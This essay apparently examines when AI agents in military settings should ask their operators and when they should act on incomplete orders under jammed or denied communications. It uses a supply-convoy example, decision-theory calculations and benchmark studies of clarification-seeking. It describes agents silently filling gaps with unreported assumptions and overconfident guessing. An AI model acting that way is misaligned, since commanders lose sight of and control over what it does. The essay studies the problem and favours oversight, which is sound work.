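# Asking or acting: AI agents with incomplete orders when military communications are degraded or cut off

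## Incomplete orders and unreliable links

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions towards a goal somebody has given it. In military use, a commander sets the goal. The agent usually works under an operator, who directs or supervises it and can answer its questions, either on their own authority or for the commander. The agent will eventually meet a gap in its orders, which is a question that affects what it should do but that the orders do not answer. It would ordinarily ask, but in war asking often fails because the enemy jams the radio, the force is keeping radio silence, or the reply would come too late to act on. Commanders have long had the same problem with human subordinates, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from that experience.

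### How an agent fills a gap

Most agents of this kind now run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it makes it an agent. The software puts the orders and the latest sensor reports into the model's input and treats some of its output as commands, such as planning a route, driving to a point or sending the operator a message. It then adds the result of each command to the input, and the cycle repeats. The software also enforces the agent's permissions, the set of actions the agent may carry out without new human input. These permissions may allow the agent to do much more on its own than the commander would want.

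Suppose the route planner has a field for whether minor roads count as usable, and the orders contain nothing about minor roads. The model can write a question to the operator, or it can just as easily enter "yes", which is an ordinary value for that field. If it enters "yes", the agent is acting on an assumption. The planner returns a route, the vehicles move, and the log shows a valid command followed by a normal result, with nothing to mark the "yes" as the agent's own. If the agent tells no one, this is silent gap-filling, which can happen without any intention to hide anything. The operator may not find out unless something goes wrong. People constantly fill gaps this way too, mostly with good results, because a driver, for example, can't stop to ask about every unstated detail before setting out.

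Better drafting would remove some gaps but not all. The U.S. Army's manual on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), says that no plan can account for every possibility, such as a route becoming impassable. Commanders also leave gaps on purpose. The manual tells them to state the result to achieve, leave the method open, and omit whatever standing procedures or common understanding already cover. Subordinates who share that background can read a short order as complete, but an agent could easily lack the background and face more gaps than the writer supposed.

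### The convoy

One example will serve throughout. An agent is driving an uncrewed supply convoy at night to an infantry company that needs ammunition before dawn. The order gives a route over a bridge, but when the convoy arrives, the bridge is down and the link to headquarters is failing. A road through a nearby village would be quick, but the order neither permits nor forbids using it. The order certainly allows a long detour.

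The commander may have left the village out to keep military traffic away from the people who live there. Or the commander may not have thought of the village, because the bridge was standing when the order went out. The order would be the same in both cases, so rereading it will not help the agent. Somebody at headquarters probably knows which is true.

### How links fail

A radio link works only while the receiver can distinguish the signal from background noise. An enemy can jam the link by transmitting on the same frequencies until the receiver can't make out the signal. Jamming affects the receiver, so a jammer close to the convoy can block messages from headquarters, including answers to the convoy's questions, while the convoy's own transmissions still get through.

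*Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth alongside electronic warfare as things that can cut an uncrewed system off from its operator. A link can also stay up but carry very little. As bandwidth (the amount of data that gets through per second) shrinks, live video fails first and short text last. The agent might still be able to send a yes-or-no question about the village road when it could no longer send pictures of it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgical robot that moves from a civilian to a military hospital, where it has to cope with narrow bandwidth, delay and an unstable signal.

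A force may cut the link itself by ordering radio silence, because the enemy can use any transmission to locate the sender. Receivers can stay on, so an agent may get new orders that it cannot ask about. Submarines routinely operate under similar limits. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) notes that direction and feedback for submarines are normally infrequent, whereas an amphibious landing under fire needs constant communication.

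Links also fail when an antenna, a relay, a satellite or the headquarters at the other end is damaged. The Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* warns that a capable enemy will hunt for all of these, down to handheld devices. Air University's *Planning to Fail* considers the loss of an entire air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and directs an air campaign. It proposes sending out the commander's objectives and limits beforehand, so that units can keep flying for hours or days after the centre is lost.

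What the link can still do matters more to the agent than why it is impaired. Communications are degraded when the link is slow, intermittent, narrow or unreliable but sometimes works. They are denied when it carries nothing usable for the period that matters. The Marine Corps Association (2025) published a fictional case of denied communications in which a Marine company on a Japanese island has heard nothing from higher headquarters for two days, and a fishing trawler offshore is emitting signals that interfere with radio and satellite links. The captain's mobile phone still works, but the message it receives is a threat telling the Americans to leave. The same link can be denied for one task and degraded for another, depending on when each is due. If it comes back at noon, it is denied for a delivery due at dawn but only degraded for a report due the next evening.

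A link that works perfectly can also be too slow. Latency is the time between sending a question and receiving a usable answer, and the radio often accounts for very little of it. The operator has to notice and understand the message, and perhaps wake the commander, who then has to decide. Under a rule of thumb the Australian Defence Force gives its officers, information that comes too late is the same as no information, and inaccurate information is worse than none. A failing link can deliver a message on time but with the wrong content. *The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017) calls this a loss of fidelity and gives the example of a message that reads "yes" when the sender said "no". Such an error would be about the worst a bad link could cause for a convoy asking about a village road.

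### Why forces expect it

In 2011 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-0*, the main American manual on joint operations, still treated the loss of communications as something to guard against. It warned that forces had grown used to communicating freely and that an adaptive enemy might quickly take that away. By 2024 the Australian Defence Force was telling commanders to assume that communications would be disrupted and denied during operations. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, written for the Atlantic Council with support from defence and AI companies, goes further and advises the US military to presume poor or no connectivity in most future operations. These are planning assumptions, and prudent planners assume somewhat worse conditions than will occur.

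Ukraine is the main reason to take them seriously. According to CSIS, drones there carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and boats also move supplies and evacuate the wounded. Nearly all of them depend on a continuous link to a human operator, and most crash or drift off course when they lose it. A single strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, can require three to six people. The obvious solution is to let the machine continue alone, but the paper is not quite consistent about whether anyone has fielded such systems. It states that no one has fielded full autonomy on the platform itself, with Russia's V2U drone the closest, but later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Either way, a convoy that replans its own journey after losing contact is at or slightly beyond the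 limit of current practice.

### Mission command

The usual military answer to unreliable communications is mission command, in which superiors set the purpose and limits and subordinates decide how to act. It began as the Prussian army's *Auftragstaktik*, which the Australian Defence Force traces to Prussian study of Napoleon's victories at Austerlitz and Jena. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, spread the idea. He held that no plan is certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and that officers on the spot must therefore make the tactical decisions. Hill and Niemi add that the technology of the time did not allow commanders to send explicit orders throughout a battle. According to the U.S. Army, American regulations of 1905 similarly held that when an order would take long to arrive, its writer should avoid detail and stress the objective.

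The method remained useful over long distances after radio arrived. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 1-1 Mission Command* uses General George Kenney as its model because he reorganised the command of his air forces in the Southwest Pacific during the Second World War to cope with distance and poor communications. NATO has since made mission command its overarching philosophy of command, though Hepworth and colleagues cite the observation that Western armies practise it quite differently.

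The opposite approach is prescriptive command, which relies on detailed orders and strict compliance. The Australian Defence Force generally favours mission command but reserves prescriptive command for cases where a miscalculation could be calamitous. It acknowledges that prescriptive command works badly when the flow of information breaks down.

Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The U.S. Army wants it no longer than a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it without the order in front of them. The Australian version also includes the method, an outline of how the commander expects to reach that end state.

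Hill and Niemi give the instruction for a subordinate out of contact as "carry out last mission orders", a phrase they credit to the 2011 *JP 3-0*. On the page they cite, however, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that a commander who loses reliable communications needs subordinates "who can act without instructions". The difference matters for the convoy, whose last orders send it over a bridge that no longer stands. The U.S. Army tells subordinates to keep to their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation, then act to achieve the intent and report when they can. If time permits, they first tell the commander what has changed and what they recommend. If they cannot get through, or would otherwise miss a fleeting opportunity, they must depart from the orders. When they are unsure whether to call or act, they should act, provided they can do so within the intent.

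That last proviso is the most important, and it is what holds up the convoy. The agent knows that the company needs ammunition by dawn, but not whether driving through the village is within what the commander intended. The manual also has subordinates weigh the benefit of acting alone against the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, which an agent that has heard from no one else is badly placed to judge.

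Hill and Niemi object to making delegation the default. They accept it for units that have lost contact, but otherwise want each decision to go to whoever understands the situation best, in time for the choice to matter. In the convoy case, that understanding is split between the agent, which has information about the bridge, and headquarters, which may know about the village. People also disagree about whether a doctrine based on trust between trained people suits a machine at all.

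### Five responses to a gap

At the broken bridge the agent can respond in five ways.

- It can ask. It sends the question and acts on the reply. Whether this is worth the delay depends on the value of information, that is, how much better the agent expects to do with an answer than without one.
- It can wait, holding its position until contact returns or new orders arrive. Waiting and asking are separate choices: the agent can wait without having sent anything, and it can ask while moving. Waiting feels neutral, but the night runs out and the company still has no ammunition.
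- It can use a fallback, an answer or action that a commander approved in advance for a stated gap when no reply can come in time. An example would be "if the bridge is down and you cannot reach us, take the detour". This works only if somebody foresaw the gap.
- It can infer an answer from the commander's intent. The purpose of the delivery favours the faster road, and the agent can point to that purpose as its reason. Whatever kept the village out of the order may never have found its way into the statement of intent.
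- It can act on a guess, with nothing from the commander to support it. The agent takes the village road because the map shows it as the shortest.

An observer can easily confuse the last two, since both may put the same trucks on the same road. Taking the detour settles the question of permission but raises another, whether ammunition that arrives after dawn is still useful. An assumption is forced when every available course, including waiting, presupposes an answer to some question of this kind.

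The agent can also combine asking and acting. The U.S. Army encourages subordinates, as far as possible, to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. The agent could send "bridge down, taking village road unless you object" and set off, although on a failing link the lack of an objection may only mean that the message never arrived. If the village road and the detour share their first stretch, it can drive that stretch while it waits for an answer and lose nothing. It can also ask, wait until the last moment when it could still arrive by dawn using the detour, and then take the detour if no answer has come. If it ends up guessing, it can record its assumption and the reason for it, and send both as soon as the link allows, perhaps while there is still time to turn the trucks round.

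## The value of asking when the answer may come late or never

The agent at the broken bridge should decide how hard to try to reach headquarters based partly on how much an answer would help it. Decision theory measures this with the value of information, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard developed in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

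To calculate the value of asking, the agent needs a value for each outcome and a probability for each possible answer. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the village road is worth 100 if headquarters permits it and −200 if headquarters forbids it. The longer detour, which the order allows, is worth 40. The agent estimates a 0.7 probability that headquarters permits the village road.

Without an answer, the village road is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−200) = 10 on average, so the agent does better taking the detour, which is worth 40. If it knew the answer, it would take the village road after a yes and the detour after a no, for an average of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. The answer is therefore worth 82 − 40 = 42. All of that value comes from the chance of a yes, since the trucks would take the detour after a no anyway.

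An answer is worth nothing if every possible reply leads to the same action. If the village road were worth only 30 even with permission, the agent would have no reason to ask about it. Leaving aside the drawbacks of asking, an answer also can't make the agent worse off on average, because the agent can ignore it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for language-model agents, provided the same actions remain open after the answer as before. Waiting for a reply can break that condition. If the reply arrives too late for the detour to reach the company by dawn, the agent has fewer choices than when it asked.

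### Clarify or commit

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turn the calculation into a procedure that a language-model agent can run whenever it has to choose between asking ("clarify") and acting ("commit").

The agent starts with a list of things the user might want, and the language model gives each a probability. For the convoy, headquarters either permits the village road or forbids it. The agent then calculates the average value of each available action and keeps the best, which is the detour at 40.

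Next the model drafts a handful of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, which have few enough possible replies to check one by one. For each question, the model predicts what the user would reply under each possibility, and the agent uses these predictions to calculate the probability of each reply. The agent then assumes it has received a given reply, has the model revise how likely each possibility is, and looks for the best action again. For a question about the village road, the value of those best actions averages 82 over the possible replies. Acting now is worth 40, so the question is worth 42.

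Finally, the agent subtracts a fixed penalty per question for the user's time and effort. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it, takes in the actual reply and starts again. Otherwise it commits to the best action it has. With a penalty of 2, the village question has a net value of 40, so the agent asks it.

The usual alternative is a confidence threshold, where the agent keeps asking until the model's confidence in its choice reaches, say, 90 per cent. This ignores how serious a mistake would be. Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with two dialogues, one about an animal (1 point for a correct guess) and one about a patient's illness (10 points). In the animal game, their agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca at only 55 per cent confidence, while a 90 per cent threshold would have kept it asking until the seventeenth question.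 In the patient's case, the threshold ended the questioning after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis, while their agent asked thirteen and got the diagnosis right.

They tested the method with two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in four domains:

- guessing which of 100 animals the user has in mind;
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients;
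- predicting which of three flights a user will prefer, after seeing five of that user's earlier choices;
- shopping on a simulated website from requests with details such as size or colour taken out.

The first two together make up a "mixed-stakes" version of the game 20 Questions. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14 there with GPT-4.1, against 11.49 for the best-tuned confidence threshold. Each score is the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis. The method identified 76 per cent of the animals and 78 per cent of the diseases, compared with 59 and 65 per cent for the threshold. It also asked more questions, about 12 per animal instead of 8.5. Asking a lot works very well when the penalty is that small, and an agent that always used its full allowance of questions scored 14.40, slightly more than the method. When the penalty rose to 0.05, that agent's score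 fell to 6.00, while the method scored about 9.1, more than any alternative.

Dong and colleagues count 18 of 20 conditions in which the method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative. That count looks a little generous, since their tables show some alternative scoring higher in five conditions, though in two of them, both in shopping, by only a hundredth or two. The two clearest losses came when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini and a penalty of 0.20 per question, the method scored −0.96 and an agent that asked nothing scored 0, so the method was still asking when it should have stopped. Asking too much is the worse error for a convoy near an enemy listening post, where each transmission could give away its position.

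### When the reply may not come

In all these tests, every question gets an immediate answer. The method leaves out three problems that a convoy with a failing link faces: the reply may never come, waiting delays the convoy, and the transmission may show the enemy where the trucks are.

All three fit into the same calculation. Let A be the value of acting now and B the value of acting with the answer. Let r be the chance that a usable answer arrives in time, D the expected loss from delay, and c the cost of asking, including the risk of transmitting. Suppose the agent asks, waits, and does what it would have done anyway if nothing comes. It can then expect

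r × B + (1 − r) × A − D − c.

Acting at once gives A. Asking is better when the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

r × (B − A) > D + c.

Asking and waiting is worthwhile when the chance of a timely answer, multiplied by the value of that answer, exceeds the expected loss from delay plus the burden of asking.

Suppose the convoy would wait a fixed ten minutes, with a loss of 1 for each minute and 2 for asking. The answer is worth 42, so asking is worthwhile when r × 42 exceeds 12, meaning the chance of a reply, r, is above about 0.29. The agent should therefore try even a link that fails two times out of three. If the trucks can leave as soon as a reply arrives, and replies take five minutes on average, they lose less time and the threshold drops to about 0.26.

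The risk of transmitting can greatly change how likely a reply must be to justify asking. If a transmission has a 1 per cent chance of drawing an attack, with a loss of 200, the expected loss from asking is 2. If good enemy direction-finding raises that chance to 10 per cent, the expected loss rises to 20 and the convoy needs a reply chance of 0.71. If the chance of an attack is above 16 per cent, asking and waiting wouldn't be worthwhile even if a reply were certain.

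The rule also treats every reply as correct. An answer is worth less if the link can turn a "no" into a "yes". If one reply in ten is reversed, the value of the answer falls from 42 to about 31.

Researchers on teams of software agents arrived at a similar rule. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, examine a system called STEAM, in which an agent tells its teammates that a shared goal is complete only if the probability of confusion, multiplied by the penalty for confusion, exceeds the penalty for sending the message. In their test case, a transport helicopter and its escort cross enemy territory, and the escort destroys a radar somewhere along the route. The transport flies low and slowly to stay hidden until it sees for itself, or hears from the escort, that the radar is gone.

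Pynadath and Tambe compared several policies over a range of penalties for sending a message and chances that the transport would see for itself. Always sending the message and never sending it each lost about 0.16 on average against a carefully calculated choice, while STEAM's simple rule lost 0.06 to 0.08. The careful choice requires going through every possible sequence of events, and the work grows exponentially with the length of the mission, which is a good reason to use a rough rule during a mission. Their model penalizes sending messages but assumes that every message arrives instantly and correctly, so it leaves out the chance of no reply.

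### Asking on the move

Most of the loss in the convoy calculation comes from the ten minutes spent standing still. If the agent can ask while driving a stretch common to both roads, and that stretch takes at least ten minutes, the delay loss is zero. Then r × 42 only has to exceed 2, so asking is worthwhile when the chance of a reply is above about 0.05. An agent with useful work to do while it waits should nearly always ask, unless transmitting is dangerous.

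Moving can also change the chance of getting a reply. *Multi-Robot Target Tracking with Sensing and Communication Danger Zones* (2024) treats the risk of jamming between two robots as depending on a robot's distance from the jammer relative to its distance from its teammate. The convoy is more likely to get a reply if the shared stretch leads away from the jammer, but if it leads towards the jammer, driving it may use up the only minutes in which a reply could get through.

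*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a similar arrangement in an office, where one person who is only sometimes available looks after many agents. An agent waiting for an answer continues with work that doesn't depend on it. The agent can also search the records for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds it. Similarly, the convoy could keep driving while it searches earlier orders for a mention of the village.

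Current language models are not naturally suited to this, because developers train them to take turns. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) proposes agents that continue to reason and act while they wait for a user or for their own tools. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) describes a way to get similar behavior without extra training, but reports that it is not yet reliable. The convoy may not need much of this ability, because ordinary software can keep the trucks on the stretch of road the routes share and pass the reply to the model when it arrives, as long as the model gets its turn before the trucks reach the fork.

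An agent could also send a message such as "bridge down, taking village road unless you object" and proceed without waiting for a reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allow for this kind of choice with an agent that compares asking first with acting and accepting a correction afterwards. The agent asks fewer questions when corrections are available. They tested that comparison on answers to ambiguous questions, where a mistake does little harm and is easier to correct than sending a truck to the wrong village.

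Suppose the convoy can turn round without loss, which favours acting first. If r is the chance that a reply, including any objection, arrives in time, then heading for the village unless an objection arrives is worth 10 + 72r. Asking while driving, and taking the detour if no reply comes, is worth 40 + 42r. At r = 0.5, acting first is worth 46 and asking is worth 61. The two are equal only when a reply is certain, so on a bad link the agent should ask for permission and take the detour if it hears nothing.

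### When to stop waiting

If the two roads split at the bridge, the agent benefits from asking only if it waits for an answer, so it needs to know how long to wait. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe the same problem with much lower stakes. In 2000, their research group used software assistants, each called Friday, to reschedule meetings and order lunch. In an early version, a Friday that had learned to leave a decision to its user would wait indefinitely for a response, while colleagues sat in the meeting room.

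The group then gave the assistants a five-minute limit, after which an assistant would decide for itself. When the limit ran out, one of them wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. How well a time limit works depends on the decision that follows it, and this assistant was making a risky decision that it was badly placed to make. The convoy is better off because it can take the detour.

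Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with planned sequences of handovers. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide, and then the agent takes the decision back. The value of such a plan depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely the human is to reply at each moment, and how fast the harm from waiting grows. The agent picks the sequence with the highest expected value. Some sequences include a step that buys time, such as putting a meeting back by 15 minutes. If the convoy can reach the infantry company on another radio, it could ask whether the ammunition could come an hour later. In an example from Scerri and colleagues, buying time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a human who is very likely to answer will do so soon anyway, and one who is very unlikely to answer won't use the extra time.

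*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using such plans to govern today's agents and extending the plans to account for the agent's permissions, whether its actions are reversible and when people are available.

One of their results is that an agent that was right to start waiting should wait indefinitely if the chance of a reply in the next minute never changes and each minute of waiting does no more harm than the one before. This is because its position after an hour is the same as at the start. Suppose the convoy knew its link was open and that an open link produces answers at a rate of 0.1 a minute, or one every ten minutes on average. Waiting another minute would then bring an expected gain of about 0.1 × 42 = 4.2 and a loss of 1, however long the trucks had already stood there.

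The convoy doesn't know that the link is open. Say it starts with a 0.5 chance that the link is open and a 0.5 chance that the enemy has jammed it completely. An open link stays silent for t minutes with probability e^(−0.1t), where e is about 2.718, and a jammed link is always silent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the link is open after t silent minutes is

0.5 × e^(−0.1t) / (0.5 × e^(−0.1t) + 0.5) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1t)).

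This starts at one half and falls for as long as the silence lasts. The next minute is worth waiting for while this probability, multiplied by 4.2, is more than 1. The agent should give up when the two are equal:

4.2 / (1 + e^(0.1t)) = 1, so e^(0.1t) = 3.2, and t = 10 × ln 3.2 ≈ 11.6 minutes.

By then the chance that the link is open has dropped to about 0.24. It will keep falling, so the agent has no reason to wait again unless something new happens, such as a burst of signal.

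The agent should also check whether the whole plan is worth starting. The chance of getting an answer within 11.6 minutes is about 0.34, which is worth 14.4. The trucks wait 9.3 minutes on average, because they sometimes leave early. Subtracting that wait and another 2 for asking leaves a gain of about 3.2 over taking the detour at once. Giving up at 10 or 13 minutes instead loses less than 0.1 of this gain, but with a limit of more than about 25 minutes, the convoy would do better never to ask.

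The starting guess about whether the link is open has more influence. If the chance is put at 0.7, the give-up time is about 20 minutes. At 0.3 it is only about 3 minutes, and the expected benefit of such a short wait is too small to justify asking, so the agent should leave straight away. The approach of dawn would shorten all of these times, because each minute of delay does more harm as the last useful departure time for the detour gets closer. The calculation also includes only one reason for silence besides a slow answer, but there are others, such as an operator who never saw the message.

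### If the probabilities are guesses

One objection is that nobody at the bridge knows the chance of permission is 0.7. The agent made the number up, and calculating to two decimal places can make a guess look like a measurement.

The agent can deal with much of this by trying other numbers and seeing whether its decision changes. The table varies the chance that headquarters permits the village road and keeps the other values the same.

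| Chance of permission | Best action without an answer | Value of the answer | Reply chance needed, waiting ten minutes | Reply chance needed, asking on the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Detour | 30 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | Detour | 36 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | Detour | 42 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | Either | 48 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | Village road | 24 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | Village road | 12 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

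If the agent thinks a reply has a 0.6 chance of arriving, it should ask at any chance of permission between 0.5 and 0.9, so it doesn't need a precise estimate of that chance. If it thinks a reply has only a 0.3 chance of arriving, its decision does depend on the estimate, but little is at stake. Asking is then better by 0.6 if the chance of permission is 0.7, and worse by 3 if it is 0.5.

In the second column, a bad guess can lead the agent to choose the worse road. If its estimate is above 0.8 and it hears nothing, it drives through the village instead of taking the detour. An agent that estimates 0.9 when the true value is 0.5 takes a road worth −50 on average instead of one worth 40. An overconfident agent also sees less reason to ask, so it is less likely to discover its mistake.

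Of the other made-up values, the value of the detour matters more than the size of the harm. Changing the harm from −200 to −1,000 doesn't change the value of the answer, because the agent was already avoiding the village. The harm would have to be smaller than 100 before the village road became the better choice without an answer. But if the detour were worth 80, the answer would be worth only 14, and a ten-minute wait would make sense only if the chance of a reply were at least 0.86.

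Varying the numbers helps only if the true values are in the range the agent tries. Dong and colleagues found their models' probabilities reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases, where the evidence is messier. Nobody has a large set of past cases for checking a model's guesses about what a particular commander would permit.

An agent can also estimate the value of asking without using probabilities. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, score a missing fact by how far the safest plan could fall short of the best choice if the planner never learned it. In the convoy example, the detour could fall at most 60 short and the village road 240 short. The detour is therefore the safer plan, and the answer could save up to 60. The measure is cautious, and it gives an unlikely permission as much weight as a likely one. It also requires the agent to notice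 which facts could change the plan, and Tang and colleagues found that language models uncovered such facts only slightly more often than facts that made no difference.

### Pricing what may be forbidden

A more serious objection is that the calculation treats breaking a prohibition as a penalty that a large enough benefit can outweigh. A commander who puts a village off limits has not agreed to exceptions for important deliveries. Suppose the company needs its ammunition by dawn and the detour would take too long, so the detour is worth 0 and the village road is still worth 10. An agent without an answer would then take the village road, despite a 3 in 10 chance that headquarters has forbidden it.

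The remedy is to remove unlawful and prohibited actions before calculating anything. Scerri and colleagues did this for their office assistants. Users could forbid actions or situations, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, and the software searched for the best plan only among those that followed the rules. If every action in a situation was forbidden, the software also ruled out that situation and any step that might lead to it. Similarly, a convoy that may not enter the village also may not turn down a lane that leads only there and is too narrow to turn round in.

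This works for actions that the agent knows are off limits, but at the bridge the agent doesn't know. Somebody has to decide beforehand how it should treat an action that may be prohibited. The cautious choice is to leave the action off its list of options until a person with the authority to permit it has done so. With a 0.7 chance of permission, this rule changes nothing, because the agent was going to take the detour anyway. With a 0.9 chance, the agent can no longer drive through the village on its own guess, so the rule also protects against an overconfident agent. The value of asking rises from 24 to 54, and the reply chance needed for a ten-minute wait falls from 0.50 to 0.22.

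Caution can lead to worse results, and the commander should decide whether to accept that risk. If the chance of permission is in fact 0.9 and no reply comes, the cautious agent gets 40, while a less cautious one would average 70. When the detour is worthless, the company may go without ammunition because the agent guarded against a ban that never existed. In some cases, caution leaves the agent with no acceptable course of action.

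The agent should treat a prohibition that headquarters can lift differently from one it can't. Headquarters can lift its own ban on the village road, so asking about it has value. But a "yes" from headquarters doesn't make an unlawful attack lawful, so permission to carry one out has no value to the agent, even when the link is good.

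## How well language-model agents judge when to ask

The calculation for the broken bridge assumes that the agent has noticed the gap in its orders and is willing to weigh it up. Several research groups have tested whether language models do this, using tasks from office work, software repair, shopping and customer service. The results show habits that a model might bring to a convoy, but not how it would handle a military order.

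### Taking details out of long tasks

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) took tasks that models could already largely do, removed details from the instructions and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models): SWE-Bench Pro, which covers repairs to real software; TheAgentCompany, which covers office work in a simulated software firm; and MCP-Atlas, which covers jobs that need a range of outside tools.

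To choose what to remove, a language model split each set of instructions into single pieces of information, such as a file name or a colour code. It scored each piece for how badly a wrong value would damage the result and how easily an agent could guess the right one. The best candidates for removal were pieces that mattered a lot and were hard to guess.

Pu and colleagues then had agents attempt the shortened tasks several times. They called a missing detail "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed, "divergent" if the results varied, and "benign" if the agents always filled it in correctly. They discarded any version that had become a different valid task, as when a request for users in one age group turns into a request for all users. They selected 285 of the remaining versions to give a planned mix of the three kinds.

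The main score is the share of tasks that an agent solved completely in at least one of three independent attempts. This overstates how often an agent would succeed on a single attempt, which is all a convoy gets. An agent with a 40 per cent chance of success on each attempt would score 78 per cent. The table gives this score for three of the five models.

| Benchmark | Model | Full instructions | Details missing, no asking | Details missing, asking allowed | Trials in which it asked |
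|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 29% | 35% | 79% |
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 32% | 37% | 18% |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
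| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points from asking questions and reached 91 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 did better than GPT-5.2 when neither could ask, but it rarely used the tool for asking and gained nothing from it. It had room to improve, since it solved 96 per cent of the tasks when given full instructions. On TheAgentCompany, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79 per cent of trials, so how often it asks depends heavily on the kind of work.

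GPT-5.2's gain may be overstated. Without asking, it failed all 31 outcome-critical versions and solved all of the other 69, even though it had solved only 84 per cent of the original tasks behind the divergent versions. This clean split suggests that Pu and colleagues sorted the versions using GPT-5.2's own attempts. If so, GPT-5.2 was probably just unlucky on some of the 31, and would have solved a few of them on a fresh attempt without asking.

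On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18 per cent of trials but gained the most per question, scoring 0.24 on the researchers' index against 0.04 for GPT-5.2. Its total gain was 4.8 points, or about four of the 85 versions. Scores can change that much without any questions, since Gemini 3 Flash's partial-progress score on SWE-Bench Pro was 7 points higher when the asking tool was available, even though it never used the tool. The results are thin evidence that a few well-chosen questions are better than many, though that may well be true.

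Agents did worse when a detail was vague than when it was missing. In a separate check with Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate was about 30 per cent when a detail was deleted and 19 per cent when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced it. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase leads agents to a confident wrong assumption, while an omission is easier to notice. An order telling the convoy to use "suitable roads" might therefore be riskier than one that doesn't mention minor roads at all.

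### Telling an unclear request from a hard task

An agent can be unsure because the task is difficult or because the request leaves something out. Asking the user mainly helps with an incomplete request, but a single confidence figure mixes the two. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had models report two numbers at every step. Action confidence is how likely the model thinks its next action is to bring the task closer to completion. Request uncertainty runs from 0, when the request leaves nothing out, to 1, when critical details are missing. If request uncertainty reaches 0.5, the agent must ask. For the convoy, deep mud on the detour would lower action confidence, while an order that leaves out the village would raise request uncertainty and prompt a call to headquarters.

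Matsnev tried this on a simulated shopping site and in a text simulation of household chores, after removing details from half of the tasks in each. Five models attempted 100 tasks per test. The main measure was the F1 score, which is high only if an agent asks about most of the incomplete requests and few of the complete ones. The average score was 0.68 on the chores, up from 0.39 for agents that gave a single confidence figure, and 0.46 on the shopping, up from 0.18.

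These gains look smaller next to an agent that asks every time, which gets an F1 score of 0.67 when half of the requests are incomplete. With the two numbers, the models chose correctly between asking and going ahead 68 per cent of the time on the chores but only 49 per cent on the shopping, about the same as tossing a coin. GPT-5.1 did particularly badly at shopping. It asked about only a tenth of the incomplete requests, and most of the requests it did ask about were complete.

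The extra reporting also seems to have distracted the models. In the failures Matsnev examined, agents argued at length about whether the request was clear and then gave little thought to the action. Average task success across all his tests fell from 28.6 to 27.0 per cent, but some drops were much larger. DeepSeek-v3.2 completed 54 per cent of the chores when it reported the single figure and 23 per cent when it reported two.

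The models' probability estimates were unreliable. The models were overconfident in every test, and raising the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the share of incomplete chores that GPT-5.1 asked about from 48 to 4 per cent. An agent at the bridge would get its probabilities from the same kind of model.

### Rewarding informative questions

The other method from June trains a model to ask better questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, added a small separate model, the clarifier, which decides whether to put a question to the user and writes it. During training, the clarifier earns a reward for each question according to how much the answer raises the probability it gives to the user's true goal:

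reward = [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)] / L

Here L is the length of the written goal in tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. Asking nothing earns zero.

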